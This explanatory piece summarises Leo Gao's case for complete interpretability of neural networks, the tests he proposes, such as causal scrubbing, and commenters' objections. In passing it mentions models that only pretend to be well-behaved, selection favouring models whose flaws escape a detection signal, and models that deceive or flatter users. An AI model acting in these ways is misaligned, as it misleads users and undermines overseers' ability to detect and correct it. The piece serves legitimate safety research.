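Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the field should aim to understand neural networks completely, rather than only to succeed on tasks. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can be misleading. Full access to a network's workings would be more like using a proper debugger. Full access would matter most when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour, such as when a model is either well-behaved or only pretending to be.

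Gao's second reason is that researchers who understand why a safety method works can predict which changes in future models would break it. Otherwise, they have little warning of when it will stop working. This is close to the argument from Joshi and colleagues, but Gao wants to rule out rival explanations by understanding the whole network.

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind that research needs good feedback, but he would get it from stricter tests of explanations. One test replaces a model's activations with the values a written explanation predicts and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another, causal scrubbing, tests whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao says the strictest tests give every existing method a score of zero. Researchers therefore have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them stricter, and he expects to replace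 these measures as their flaws become clear.

Gao points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out other important parts of the model. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao expects the technique can be extended to existing models and acknowledges that complete understanding may be impossible.

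A commenter on his post doubts that it is possible even in principle. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Researchers could settle for strong but incomplete arguments, but the commenter thinks this would be hard to tell apart from the pragmatic approach. Such arguments are also difficult to make in practice, because when a researcher removes one component of a model, others can compensate.

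Another commenter defends the ambitious approach because optimisation can undermine simpler methods. Once developers use a signal to decide which models to keep, they favour models whose problems the signal misses. This is less risky than training directly against the signal, but the risk remains. A full explanation might be harder to evade and could help developers correct the underlying cause.

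Gao's strictest tests could in theory provide the single measure that this debate lacks. If researchers could replace every activation with a human-readable explanation and the model still behaved identically in all circumstances, that would be strong evidence that the explanation was complete. But an imperfect score on these tests, like reconstruction error, doesn't show how important the missing part is. An explanation that preserves 95% of a model's performance might leave out something trivial or the mechanism that makes the model deceive people.

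Google DeepMind's team wants reverse-engineering to continue, but wants to judge it by its results on tasks too. This seems reasonable for explanations that are still incomplete. If a circuit explains when a model will flatter its user, researchers should be able to use that circuit to predict and prevent flattery in new conversations. They can already test this on the same panel of tasks they would use for a probe or an activation oracle.
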